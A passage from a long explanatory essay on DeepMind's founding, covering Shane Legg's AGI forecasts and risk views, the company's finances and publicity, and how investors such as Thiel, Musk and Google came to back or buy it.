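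Most of the afternoon was about how to build intelligent machines. The first 30 or so slides took about 100 minutes. Legg described a program called MC-AIXI, a cut-down version of Hutter's perfect agent that a real computer could run. It had learned noughts and crosses, simple mazes and a version of Pac-Man without anyone programming in the best strategies, and was starting on draughts. Another dozen slides covered topics including research on the brain's reward system. Legg had asked scientists in that field whether they would understand it well by 2020, and they typically said they would well before then.

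According to Mallaby's biography, Hassabis bonded with Legg in 2009 at a lecture on this danger. It may have been the Halloween lecture. If so, Hassabis would have heard a long account of general-purpose learning, games and the brain, all of which already interested him, followed by a warning on the last slide. He could have come away wanting to work with Legg without caring much about the warning. Mallaby's version rests on memories from long afterwards. Wood's report, written two days after the Halloween lecture, shows what Legg was saying at the time, but not what Hassabis made of it.

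Within about a year, Legg had helped start one of the research groups his scenario warned about. He could have justified this by arguing that other groups would build AGI anyway, so people who understood the danger should be among the leaders. "Funding safe AGI" makes this explanation believable, though people who simply want to build something tend to find the same argument convincing.

### A founder's answers in 2011

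In 2011, when DeepMind was already operating, Legg answered written questions about AI risk for LessWrong, a website closely connected with Yudkowsky. He gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or disaster interfered.

Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. Asked how likely human extinction would be if people built AI badly, he said it depended on the time scale. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that the AI would be badly done, so these figures are not his estimate of the overall risk from AI, though people sometimes quote them that way.

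Legg was unsure about the explosion of machine intelligence that many in the risk community expected. He thought the designers of a human-level AGI would probably scale it up to something much more capable themselves, and that the machine would begin improving itself after that. The process might then go very fast, or it might turn out to be impossible because even the best algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power.

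Legg still disagreed with the Singularity Institute on strategy. When asked in the questionnaire whether researchers needed to make AI provably friendly before trying to solve general intelligence, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem. Theorists could consider some issues in advance, he said, but because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, an abstract analysis of the rest would be "very shaky". One reader objected that researchers could study a range of possible designs and check which were safe without trying to build any. That is a fair objection, although in 2011 nobody knew which designs to study.

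He also thought that awareness of the risk was too low, but worried that when it rose, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. A founder who believed this would have a reason to keep quiet about AGI in public, even if he thought about its dangers constantly. DeepMind's uninformative home page is therefore compatible with the risk framing, but a company with no such fears might have written the same page.

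The last question was what milestone would mean human-level AI was within five years. Legg chose a machine that could learn to play "a really wide range of games" from what it perceived, and could carry its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's Atari program later achieved the first part, but it learned each game separately.

### How much came from the risk community

Legg's background makes it harder to credit DeepMind's science to Hassabis and see Legg only as the one who feared AI. At the time of the Halloween lecture, Legg was working at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, and in it he described experiments on the brains of genetically modified mice. A year later, Hassabis gave a talk on combining neuroscience with machine learning. Studying the brain for its algorithms suited Hassabis's training, but Legg had also been following research on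 the brain's reward system and had worked on reinforcement learning for years. The two probably developed the research plan together.

DeepMind's decision to start with games could also have come from either man. Hassabis had loved games since childhood, while Legg had a theoretical reason to like them. By his definition, an intelligent agent has to succeed in many environments, and a collection of games is an easy way to provide them.

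The risk community seems to have contributed little to the technical side. Goertzel encouraged Legg's interest in general intelligence, Hutter supplied the theory and a Swiss public funder paid for the research. Yudkowsky may have made Legg think seriously about superintelligence, but Legg and Hassabis pursued the kind of design that the Singularity Institute considered reckless. Legg's contact with the community also led the founders to Peter Thiel.

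The community probably had more influence on how Legg understood what he was building. He used its term "Friendly AI" when discussing the danger, and he answered its questionnaire after DeepMind had started. According to TIME, he also liked to talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it might pose, partly because many people found the idea "completely bonkers" and he wanted to see how they would react. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that conversations with Legg made her worry about her children's future.

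By 2023 Legg had started an internal group for employees interested in AGI, with about 600 members, roughly a quarter of the staff. He was also leading the company's technical AGI safety work. He thought there was a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have worked out how to make AGI behave as intended, and said that many pessimists had failed to account for recent progress. By then he had moved far from the Singularity Institute's expectations, if he had ever fully shared them.

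So from the beginning, DeepMind had a founder, Legg, who believed the danger was real. It is much harder to argue that DeepMind existed because of that danger. Hassabis had his own reasons for wanting AGI, and Legg's interest in building it owed at least as much to Kurzweil, Goertzel and Hutter as to Yudkowsky. Without the risk community, Legg might still have joined Hassabis to build AGI, though he might have given the people they hired fewer warnings about the danger.

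### Minimal AGI

Legg later gave the definition he had left out in 2002. He uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. "Full AGI" could do everything human minds are capable of, including inventing new physics or composing great symphonies. Superintelligence would go far beyond that, though Legg says he has found serious problems with every precise definition of it he has tried.

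He has also proposed a test for minimal AGI. Examiners would first give the system thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and failing any one of them would rule it out. If it passed, a team would spend a month or two looking for an ordinary mental task it could not do, using any method they liked, including looking inside the system. If they found none, Legg would accept that it was AGI for practical purposes. In December 2025 he said that existing systems fell short because they were poor at learning new skills over a long period and at visual reasoning, such as judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away.

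Most people could pass this test, unlike Hassabis's relativity test. Legg defends the lower bar by saying that many people would not count as generally intelligent if it were much higher, rather than by citing the danger of losing control. He also doesn't think minimal AGI would necessarily transform the world, since a typical person isn't an Einstein.

Legg expects AI to go well beyond the human level. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre might use 200 megawatts, and that signals travel at about 30 metres per second in the brain but at the speed of light in a machine. These figures suggest there is a lot of room above human intelligence, but they do not show how much of it anyone can use, a doubt Legg himself raised in 2011.

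In September 2026 Legg became managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and its effects. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that its launch essay defined AGI the way Hassabis does. Legg would call that full AGI. The essay also named loss of control over future self-improving systems as a concern. Legg told the Financial Times that month that AI's capabilities must not advance faster than safety measures. He thought it was too early to say AGI had arrived and repeated his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

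Legg's forecast date had hardly moved since he read Kurzweil's book, but what he was forecasting had become more precise. In 2011 he had complained that "human level" was vague, because a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others. His definition of minimal AGI avoids this problem, because a system fails if it lacks even one ordinary mental ability, however good it is at everything else.

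## The case that it served to win money and independence

Hassabis and Legg wanted to build AGI before they founded DeepMind, so the company's business needs can't explain where the ambition came from, though they may explain why the company kept talking about it. DeepMind sold nothing to the public, lost hundreds of millions of pounds and belonged to a parent company that could have closed it. A mission to "solve intelligence" gave Google a reason to keep funding it and scientists a reason to join, whether or not the founders believed in it.

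### What DeepMind cost Google

British law requires companies of DeepMind's size to publish accounts. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reported that all of DeepMind's revenue in 2016 came from other parts of Alphabet. Its administrative costs rose that year from £54 million to £164 million, mostly because of pay, according to City AM's *Google's DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent*.

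In 2017, DeepMind lost £282 million. It charged Alphabet companies £54 million, which covered just over a quarter of its £200 million staff bill. Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* cites Hassabis's figure of about 700 employees, so the bill averaged roughly £285,000 per employee, including pensions and travel. A spokeswoman said most of the revenue came from work for Google, such as cooling its servers and helping with Google Assistant.

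Staff costs almost doubled again in 2018, to £398 million, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. By then DeepMind had debts of £1.04 billion due within a year, including £883 million owed to Alphabet, according to City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) reported that Google's Irish unit then waived a £1.1 billion loan in 2019. Google was therefore supporting DeepMind both by being its only important customer and by forgiving a loan.

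DeepMind reported its first profit in 2020, after its turnover more than tripled. Its expenses rose only from £717 million to £780 million, according to TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google's business* (2021). DeepMind gave no specific reason for the jump in revenue. A source quoted in Hellard's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* said that what Alphabet pays for internal services "can be entirely arbitrary".

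The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), those for 2023 come from the 2024 edition, and those for 2024 come from the edition signed in July 2025.

| Year | Turnover (£m) | Profit or loss (£m) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40.3 | −126.6 (before tax) | Business Insider |
| 2017 | 54.4 | −281.9 (before tax) | Business Insider |
| 2018 | 102.8 | −470.2 | Bloomberg |
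| 2019 | 265.5 | −476.6 | Thomson |
| 2020 | 826.2 | 43.8 | Hellard |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 102 | DeepMind |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 61 | DeepMind |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 113 | DeepMind |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 174 | DeepMind |

From 2021, other Alphabet companies provided all of DeepMind's turnover, as payment for research and development, and it rose and fell with DeepMind's costs. In 2022 costs fell by £244 million and turnover fell by £284 million. In 2023 costs rose by £381 million and turnover rose by £446 million. Google seems to have been covering DeepMind's costs and adding a margin. If so, the profits are very weak evidence of what the research was worth to anyone else. Even in the profitable years, the directors relied on a written promise from Google to support the company for at least another 12 months.

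### Publicity as leverage

A laboratory in this position needs its owner's continued support. Hodson argues that favourable publicity gave DeepMind leverage over Google, and that DeepMind had to keep producing it. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer, was taking an interest in subsidiaries that lost money, and the company had already put its internet provider, Google Fiber, on hold. AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated" too.

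Famous results made that less likely. DeepMind had won at Go and built one program that found signs of disease in eye scans and another that taught itself chess. These successes were especially welcome while critics were accusing Google of invading people's privacy and spreading fake news. Hodson calls the careful way DeepMind unveiled its advances part of a strategy of "managing up".

Publicity was only one of Hassabis's protections, though. Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, sympathised with him and had long been interested in AI. Many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, which would rather have kept them in a semi-independent laboratory than lost them to Facebook or Apple. Publicity also didn't save DeepMind Health, which worked with British hospitals. Google took it over in November 2018, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. It is hard to tell how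 much the headlines helped the rest of DeepMind survive.

### The 40% energy saving

DeepMind's best-known service to Google was a program for cooling data centres. The original announcement, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016), reported a 40% reduction in the energy used for cooling, which is only a small part of what a data centre consumes. Hodson instead writes that DeepMind said in 2016 it had reduced Google's energy bill by 40%.

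The team trained neural networks on past readings, such as temperatures, power and pump speeds, from thousands of sensors. One set predicted how efficiently the building would use energy. Two more predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend settings that broke the operating limits. The team tried the system in a live data centre, turning its recommendations on and off. With them on, the centre consistently used 40% less energy for cooling.

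Engineers compare data centres by dividing the building's total energy use by the energy its computers use. Anything above 1 is overhead. Evans and Gao reported that the overhead fell by 15%. Suppose the computers use 100 units of energy and everything else uses 12, of which cooling takes 4.5. A 40% cut in cooling saves 1.8 units, which is 15% of the overhead but only 1.6% of the building's total. Even in a very wasteful building, whose overhead equalled its computers' consumption, a 15% cut in overhead would save only 7.5% of the total.

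The claim grew as others repeated it. eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) reported a 15% cut in "overall energy usage". Evans and Gao did not write that, and they were still planning to roll the system out more widely, but their headline made it easy to mistake a test in one data centre for a saving across the company.

Some insiders told Hodson that DeepMind's boasts were overblown, because Google had been using algorithms to optimise its data centres since before DeepMind existed. A Google employee said DeepMind wanted publicity so that it could "claim some value added within Alphabet". Evans and Gao themselves wrote that Google had begun applying machine learning to the problem two years earlier and that DeepMind's researchers had joined in the past few months. Their test compared the building with and without machine learning, so it could not show how much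 DeepMind had added to what Google's team had already built.

This episode fits the third account well. The World Economic Forum's *Google harnesses the power of AI to cut energy use* (2016) presented the result as the first commercial use Google had revealed for DeepMind, in the same year that DeepMind's costs tripled. Evans and Gao described the software in the language of the mission, calling it a "general-purpose framework" and suggesting it could help with power plants, factories and climate change. The saving was real, but the achievement was much smaller than many readers would have thought.

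### What DeepMind offered scientists

The mission also helped DeepMind hire. In *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023), a former employee said the company "bought academia" by taking on professors and graduates who would otherwise have stayed in universities. The same person said recruits at first expected only to do research, without having to bring in money. That would have appealed to academics, though the salaries must have helped too. Hellard writes that many leading researchers earned £1 million a year or more.

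Scientists also want to publish, and DeepMind let them publish a lot. In 2022 it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures Smith cites from the search company Zeta Alpha. But by 2019 some researchers had complained to Hodson that they needed several layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper. DeepMind believed it had to proceed carefully to avoid frightening the public with the prospect of AGI. This explanation could have been true, but it was also convenient, because the same controls helped DeepMind manage the press.

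By 2025 DeepMind's reason for holding papers back was commercial. The Financial Times reported in April that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. In an extract on Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), one researcher said of Google's best-known AI research, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

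DeepMind's years of open publishing are a fair objection to the third account, but only moderate evidence that the company put science first. A company interested only in money would have kept more to itself, and would hardly have given universities £8.1 million for research in 2017 with no conditions, or later released its protein database for free. But publishing also attracted scientists and generated the publicity DeepMind needed. DeepMind had little to lose by publishing while it had no product to protect, and it restricted publication once competitors could profit from the papers.

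After DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023, products took priority. Sid Jayakumar, who had spent seven years at DeepMind, told Smith that morale fell among some of the people doing more fundamental research, who felt that the work they had joined to do was no longer the priority. Jayakumar thought the change was right. If DeepMind had promised open-ended research partly to recruit people, it risked losing them when it stopped keeping that promise.

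### Did the claims follow the money?

If the mission was mainly a way to get support, we would expect DeepMind to have emphasized it more when its money or independence was in doubt. Its replies to questions about its accounts offer some support for this. When the 2016 accounts showed costs tripling, a spokesperson told City AM that the company would keep investing in its "scientific mission". A year later, in a statement printed by Business Insider, Hassabis responded to news of the £282 million loss by describing a "long-term scientific mission to solve intelligence". In December 2020 a spokesperson responded to another large loss by pointing to DeepMind's success in predicting protein structures.

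But the pattern isn't consistent. When the 2018 accounts showed a loss of £470 million and more than £1 billion of debt, a spokesperson told City AM about the great strides made by the "DeepMind for Google" team. This was a commercial answer, though a scientific one would have been at least as useful. Google also waived the £1.1 billion loan before the protein result of November 2020, so that result cannot have persuaded it, although an earlier version of the program had done well in 2018.

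DeepMind didn't drop the mission when it became profitable either. In its accounts for 2022, it still aimed to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". The wording changed in the accounts for 2023, after the merger, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives". The mention of science disappeared when DeepMind became central to Google's products, which suggests that DeepMind did adapt the wording to its owner's needs. The description attached to Google DeepMind's website still includes "solving intelligence, to advance science".

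The events of August 2026 can be read either way. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close on the day he gave up running the laboratory. In *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026), engineers said that power was moving to California and that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Google was also months late with its most powerful model and had pledged up to $205 billion of capital spending for the year. Hassabis and Pichai therefore both had reasons to talk up AGI. But in the same announcement Pichai called Hassabis's work on it "vitally important to Alphabet and humanity", so by then Hassabis hardly needed to talk about AGI to win Google over. AI had also improved enormously, which is a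 good reason to say that AGI is closer.

A bigger problem with this test is that DeepMind nearly always had money or independence at stake, so almost any grand claim would seem to confirm the account. Decisions that required the founders to give something up are more informative. According to Hodson, Hassabis did not need to sell to Google in 2014, since DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched out a plan to pay for research by designing games. He sold anyway, for access to Google's money and computers. Google's cash then let DeepMind's scientists do open-ended research with less worry about revenue, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

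Hassabis and Suleyman later tried to take DeepMind out of Google, with a pledge of $1 billion from the investor Reid Hoffman. At the rate DeepMind lost money in 2018, the money would have lasted about 21 months, or less if Alphabet had stopped buying its services. If the founders had mainly wanted secure funding, they would have stayed at Google. The attempt fits the claim that the mission served to win independence much better, since they clearly wanted to be independent.

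### Useful or insincere?

None of this makes the mission insincere. People often believe things that are also useful to them, and Hassabis would have needed money and independence even more if he really intended to build AGI. A founder who just wanted funding could also have chosen an easier story to sell. In 2010, venture capitalists laughed at the idea of building something close to human-level intelligence, according to a review of Mallaby's biography in The Wire, an Indian news site.

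The insiders who doubted the energy claim accused DeepMind of exaggerating a result, not of inventing a purpose. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "messianic" and so consumed with winning the race that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Calling him messianic implies that he believes in what he is doing.

Mallaby is not a neutral judge of this. In their mostly favourable review in The Wire, Deepanshu Mohan and Aman Chain say his admiration for Hassabis "sometimes tips into advocacy". They think he writes about Suleyman with his mind already made up, and says too little about the writers and artists whose work trained AI systems and the labour the industry depends on. His book also rests on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, so its account of Hassabis's motives calls for caution. But Hodson, who got no interview and was far more sceptical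 about DeepMind's publicity, also concluded that Hassabis cared about money only as a means to his life's work.

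## What DeepMind's first investors heard in the pitch

In 2010 DeepMind had no product, no revenue and no plan for earning any. Tremendous, an angel investor's blog, counts these among the good reasons for turning Hassabis down, as almost everyone did. It also lists his lack of experience, which is unfair because he had founded and run a games studio, although it had closed. Scientists were doubtful too. *Investor relations is shaping the future*, an article in the newsletter The Breakdown based on Mallaby's biography, reports that a prominent AI researcher told Hassabis his idea was "just nonsense".

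Anyone who invested must have wanted something other than a normal business. Their motives varied a lot, and only a few seem to have been thinking about the dangers of AI.

David Gammon, one of DeepMind's first investors, spent 17 years in investment banking before setting up Rockspring, a family firm that backs young technology companies. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *David Gammon HonFREng* mentions his passion for computing and AI. He was ready to put money into DeepMind, but he wanted Hassabis and Suleyman to come to his home and pitch to his wife and three sons as well. Hassabis would lose the vote of the youngest son, who was in middle school, if he couldn't explain the company to him.

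The whole family voted yes. Hassabis later told Mallaby that he couldn't have got DeepMind started without Gammon, though he still sounded a little offended: "I mean, I'm a serious scientist." Gammon appears to have had no connection with the Singularity Summit, so at least one person outside that circle was willing to back DeepMind in 2010.

### An evening at Thiel's house

Peter Thiel wrote the biggest cheque, and Hassabis had sought it. Hodson writes that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Summit because he wanted one minute with Thiel. His lecture on the brain and AGI gave him a reason to be there.

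Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reconstructed what happened next in *Ego, fear and money*, for the New York Times. A longer version of the article, ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), explains that the founders got speaking slots at the conference through Yudkowsky, whom one of Hassabis's two colleagues (evidently Legg) had met years before. As speakers, they could count on an invitation to a party at Thiel's townhouse in San Francisco.

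At the party, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, the host. Hassabis assumed many other guests would ask Thiel for money, so he tried only to get a second meeting. He knew Thiel loved chess, and there was a chessboard in the living room. He told Thiel that players count a bishop and a knight as worth the same, but the best players understand how different their strengths are, and this creates a deep tension in the game. Thiel was charmed and invited the founders back the next day.

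DeepMind's founders made their pitch in Thiel's kitchen. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, they proposed to build AGI with methods inspired by the brain, measure their progress on games, and rely on growing computing power. This was a sensible pitch after half a century of disappointing AI research, because earlier researchers had neglected the brain as a source of methods and faster computers were a reason to expect better results. Games would let an investor see whether the approach was working. Hagey's summary of the pitch doesn't mention the dangers of AGI, although Thiel had been funding a conference where people discussed them.

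Accounts of Thiel's reaction differ. Hagey says Thiel balked at first, but Hassabis said in a 2017 talk that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting", as quoted in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023). Hassabis also recalled in the talk that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and doubted that anyone could build a big technology company outside Silicon Valley. Thiel may have liked the idea immediately and still needed persuading about London.

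Thiel probably needed little persuading about AGI. Hodson describes him as an even more fervent believer than Hassabis, and he wanted the Singularity to come soon because he thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. According to a LessWrong *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because backing it was so clearly contrarian.

Thiel seems to have invested because he shared the AI risk community's belief that superintelligence was possible, rather than its fear of the result. He could have got that belief from Kurzweil or his own reading, but he was funding Yudkowsky's institute and conference, so the community probably helped keep him interested. There is no good evidence that fear of AGI influenced his decision.

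### Thiel's £1.4 million

Thiel invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind. In return, his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, got nearly half of the company, which valued DeepMind at about $5 million. Hagey gives the investment as $2.25 million and Hodson as £1.4 million, which is the same amount at the exchange rate of the time, about $1.60 to the pound. Metz and colleagues give both figures, and Mallaby gives $2.3 million.

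Mallaby dates the investment to December 2010. Companies House records show that DeepMind issued shares on 22 December and again on 25 February 2011. Startup-Book's *Two great recent startup stories* (2025), which reconstructs DeepMind's ownership, puts the first round at £2 million and dates it to February. Most likely Thiel's money arrived in December and much of the remaining £600,000 followed in February, around the time Gammon became a director.

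Luke Nosek, who had co-founded PayPal and Founders Fund with Thiel, joined the board that spring to represent the fund. A DeepMind spokesperson later said "the founders always held a board majority", according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. The company register does not support this for the first year. From April 2011 until about the end of the year, the registered directors were Hassabis, Gammon and Nosek, so investors held two of the three seats. Legg and Suleyman became directors only around the time of the second funding round. The founders may have had extra votes, which a list of directors would not show.

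Thiel's name was also useful to DeepMind. In 2012 Larry Wasserman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that Legg had told him neuroscience and machine learning had both made huge progress, and that DeepMind would combine them to build a system that thinks. Wasserman thought this sounded crazy until Legg listed the "famous billionaires" who had invested, according to a passage quoted by TechCrunch. His note is one of the few surviving records of the pitch from the time, and it gives some reason to doubt that the scientific argument won people over.

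### Musk and Tallinn

DeepMind raised another £15 million between December 2011 and early 2012, and £25 million in 2013, according to Startup-Book. Two of the investors who joined after the first round were clearly interested in the dangers of AI.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, was a prominent supporter of the AI risk community. He took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, and he has corrected people who name him with Thiel as one of the investors who got the company started. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He became a director around the time of the second round, which is unusual for such a small shareholder. The founders may have wanted his advice more than his money, and Legg at least would have had a lot to discuss with him.

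Elon Musk is the best example of an investor attracted by the danger of AI. About two years after the Summit, Hassabis met him at a conference organised by Founders Fund, which had also invested in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Hassabis arranged to tour SpaceX, and the two men had lunch in the cafeteria. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them too.

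Musk was speechless, since he hadn't thought of that. According to Metz and colleagues, he invested soon afterwards to be closer to the technology. They were writing more than ten years after the lunch, and the story has probably become neater with retelling. Still, it was Hassabis who raised the danger, although most accounts of DeepMind associate that subject with Legg. Hassabis may have been sincere, but he had also spent a year preparing to talk to Thiel about chess, so he would surely have noticed that Musk worried about the end of civilisation.

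By the time Google bought DeepMind, the shares were divided like this, according to the company's annual return as reported by Pulse:

| Shareholder | Shares | Share of company |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% |
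| Everyone else | 6,358,011 | 38.8% |

Founders Fund owned more than any one founder but less than the three together. Musk and Tallinn held about 4% between them. That understates how much they invested compared with Thiel, because early shares were much cheaper, but they were still minor owners. The large group at the bottom includes Tallinn and presumably Horizons Ventures, which TechCrunch names as a major investor. Most of the others' reasons for investing are unknown, so the danger could have mattered to more of them than these figures suggest.

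### Atari and the money that nearly ran out

In the third funding round, DeepMind's selling point was its Atari program, which was good marketing as well as good science. As Mallaby points out, potential investors had grown up playing Atari games. They could also judge the result without understanding the method, and be impressed by it without believing in superintelligence or fearing it.

Hassabis hoped to raise $65 million, and the round was almost complete when Founders Fund, which was supposed to lead it, broke a promise to invest $10 million. By late 2012 Thiel had decided that DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream, according to the LessWrong *Book Review*. As the reviewer notes, "too mainstream" is a bizarre complaint about an AGI company in 2012, but it fits an investor who had liked the idea for being unpopular. Someone who had invested to keep AGI safe would have had more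 reason to stay involved as other companies took an interest in AI.

Hassabis found a replacement at the last moment, after DeepMind had nearly missed its payroll. This is hard to reconcile with Hodson's report that the company had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. The two accounts may describe different months. Companies House lists four share issues between March and December 2013, so DeepMind could have been nearly broke at the start of the year and comfortable by the end. But if Startup-Book's figure of £25 million is right, the round raised only about $39 million, well short of the target. Hassabis may have had enough money to keep going in 2013 but good reason to dread the next round.

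### What Google was buying

Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, heard about DeepMind before Google approached the company. Musk may have helped by boasting to Page about his own investment in it. Alan Eustace, who worked for Page and was putting together a set of AI teams, then emailed Hassabis "out of the blue" to say that Page considered him one of the people doing revolutionary work in AI. Page also saw a demonstration of the Atari program and, Metz and colleagues write, "wanted in".

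Google probably wanted the researchers most. In late 2012 it had paid $44 million, or nearly $15 million a person, to hire Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, who had just shown how well a neural network could recognise objects in photographs. DeepMind had fewer than 100 employees when Google bought it, so at $650 million, the price given by both Mallaby and Metz and colleagues, Google paid more than $6.5 million for each of them. DeepMind had no product, but by 2014 the best AI researchers were expensive whether or not they talked about AGI.

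Page was also personally interested in the long-term goal. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page once said that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. He told Hassabis, who was tired of justifying himself to investors, that he could spend his career trying to build something like Google or use Google's resources to build AGI now. Hassabis thought this was "a pretty good argument". He told Mallaby that he had reasoned, "I'll get a shitload of computers and then I'll solve intelligence."

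Facebook offered the founders more money than Google did. Hassabis turned it down partly because Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, didn't seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Zuckerberg also would not accept the conditions on safety and military use that Google agreed to. Hassabis later estimated, according to the newsletter The AI Corner, that DeepMind would have needed $7 billion to compete on its own, about a hundred times what it had raised in its three rounds.

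Page seems to have accepted those conditions without sharing the worry behind them. In an argument with Musk, he described a future in which people merge with intelligent machines and many kinds of intelligence compete. When Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours humans over digital life. Page saw AGI as an attractive goal and DeepMind as a good team to pursue it.

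### How Musk's stake led to OpenAI

Metz and colleagues date this argument to Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Fortune (2023), citing Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes a similar fight at a birthday party in 2013, after which Musk approached Hassabis. The argument may well have happened more than once. The earlier date would help explain why Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. Hassabis chose Google, mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

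Musk made a profit on the sale but lost his influence over DeepMind. In late 2015 he helped found OpenAI, a rival laboratory that started as a non-profit. He, Thiel, the investor Reid Hoffman and others pledged $1 billion to it. According to ABS News Service, OpenAI promised to protect the world from Page's vision. Hassabis was furious, because Musk and Hoffman had recently attended a private DeepMind meeting on safety and heard the company's plans. He had hoped to bring the best researchers together in a single project, somewhat like the Manhattan Project, and OpenAI made this far less likely.

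Musk also came to fear Hassabis himself. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, sent Musk and Altman an email that became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company. He wrote that Musk was concerned Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that he and his colleague Greg Brockman shared that concern. He argued that it therefore made no sense to give Musk the control he wanted over OpenAI, since Musk could then become a dictator himself.

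At the SpaceX lunch, Hassabis had talked about machines that might turn on people. Five years later, Musk and his colleagues were at least as worried about who would control the machines. Warning Musk about AGI had helped DeepMind raise money, but it also gave him a reason to fund a competitor once he had lost his say in the company.

### Would DeepMind have found the money anyway?

Altman's February 2023 post was right that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find money. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* quotes Altman as also calling Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman knew about that decision firsthand, but he had no part in DeepMind's first funding round. Crediting Yudkowsky with speeding up AGI was also a good way to tease one of OpenAI's harshest critics.

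None of DeepMind's founders seems to have responded to the post publicly. Hassabis gave the New York Times his own version later that year, saying he had been "preparing for that meeting for a year" and had planned to start the conversation with chess. He gave most of the credit to his own planning, which deserves some of it.

Hassabis would probably have spoken to Thiel even without Yudkowsky's introduction, since he was already in Thiel's living room and had something to say about bishops and knights in chess. The invitation was harder to get. Hassabis had wanted one for a year, and it came through Legg's connection with Yudkowsky.

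Finding another investor like Thiel would have been harder still. Mallaby writes that in 2010 "there was no other capital available", which slightly exaggerates, since there was also Gammon. But Thiel supplied 70% of the first round. Without his money, the remaining £600,000 would have paid six researchers for a year at about £100,000 each, the salary The AI Corner gives, with nothing left for computers or an office. DeepMind needed someone rich who already took AGI seriously, and the Summit was one of the few places to find such a person.

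Thiel's investment also helped DeepMind attract other money. Hassabis met Musk through Founders Fund, Musk may have drawn Page's attention to DeepMind, and the list of billionaires involved made the plan sound respectable to people like Wasserman. Without the Summit, the company could have missed out on much more than its first £1.4 million.

On the other hand, DeepMind might not have waited long for another chance. Neural networks became fashionable at the end of 2012, and companies that had ignored AI began bidding for researchers. Hassabis and Legg could probably have raised money then with much the same plan. But they would have been two years behind, and they would not have had the team they had hired cheaply or the Atari program that impressed Page. Google might have offered them jobs instead of buying their company.

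## Whether neuroscience shaped what DeepMind built

In Thiel's kitchen, DeepMind's founders proposed to build AGI with methods inspired by the brain. That was an easy promise to make, since almost any program that learns resembles the brain in some way. If neuroscience shaped DeepMind's work, its researchers should have taken at least one method from brain science that they would probably have missed, or not trusted, without it.

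### Memory, imagination and a disputed brain scan

Hassabis's best-known work in neuroscience connected memory with imagination. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) tested five people with amnesia and damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, along with ten matched healthy people. Each participant had to invent and describe ten scenes, such as a visit to a museum or something that might happen next weekend.

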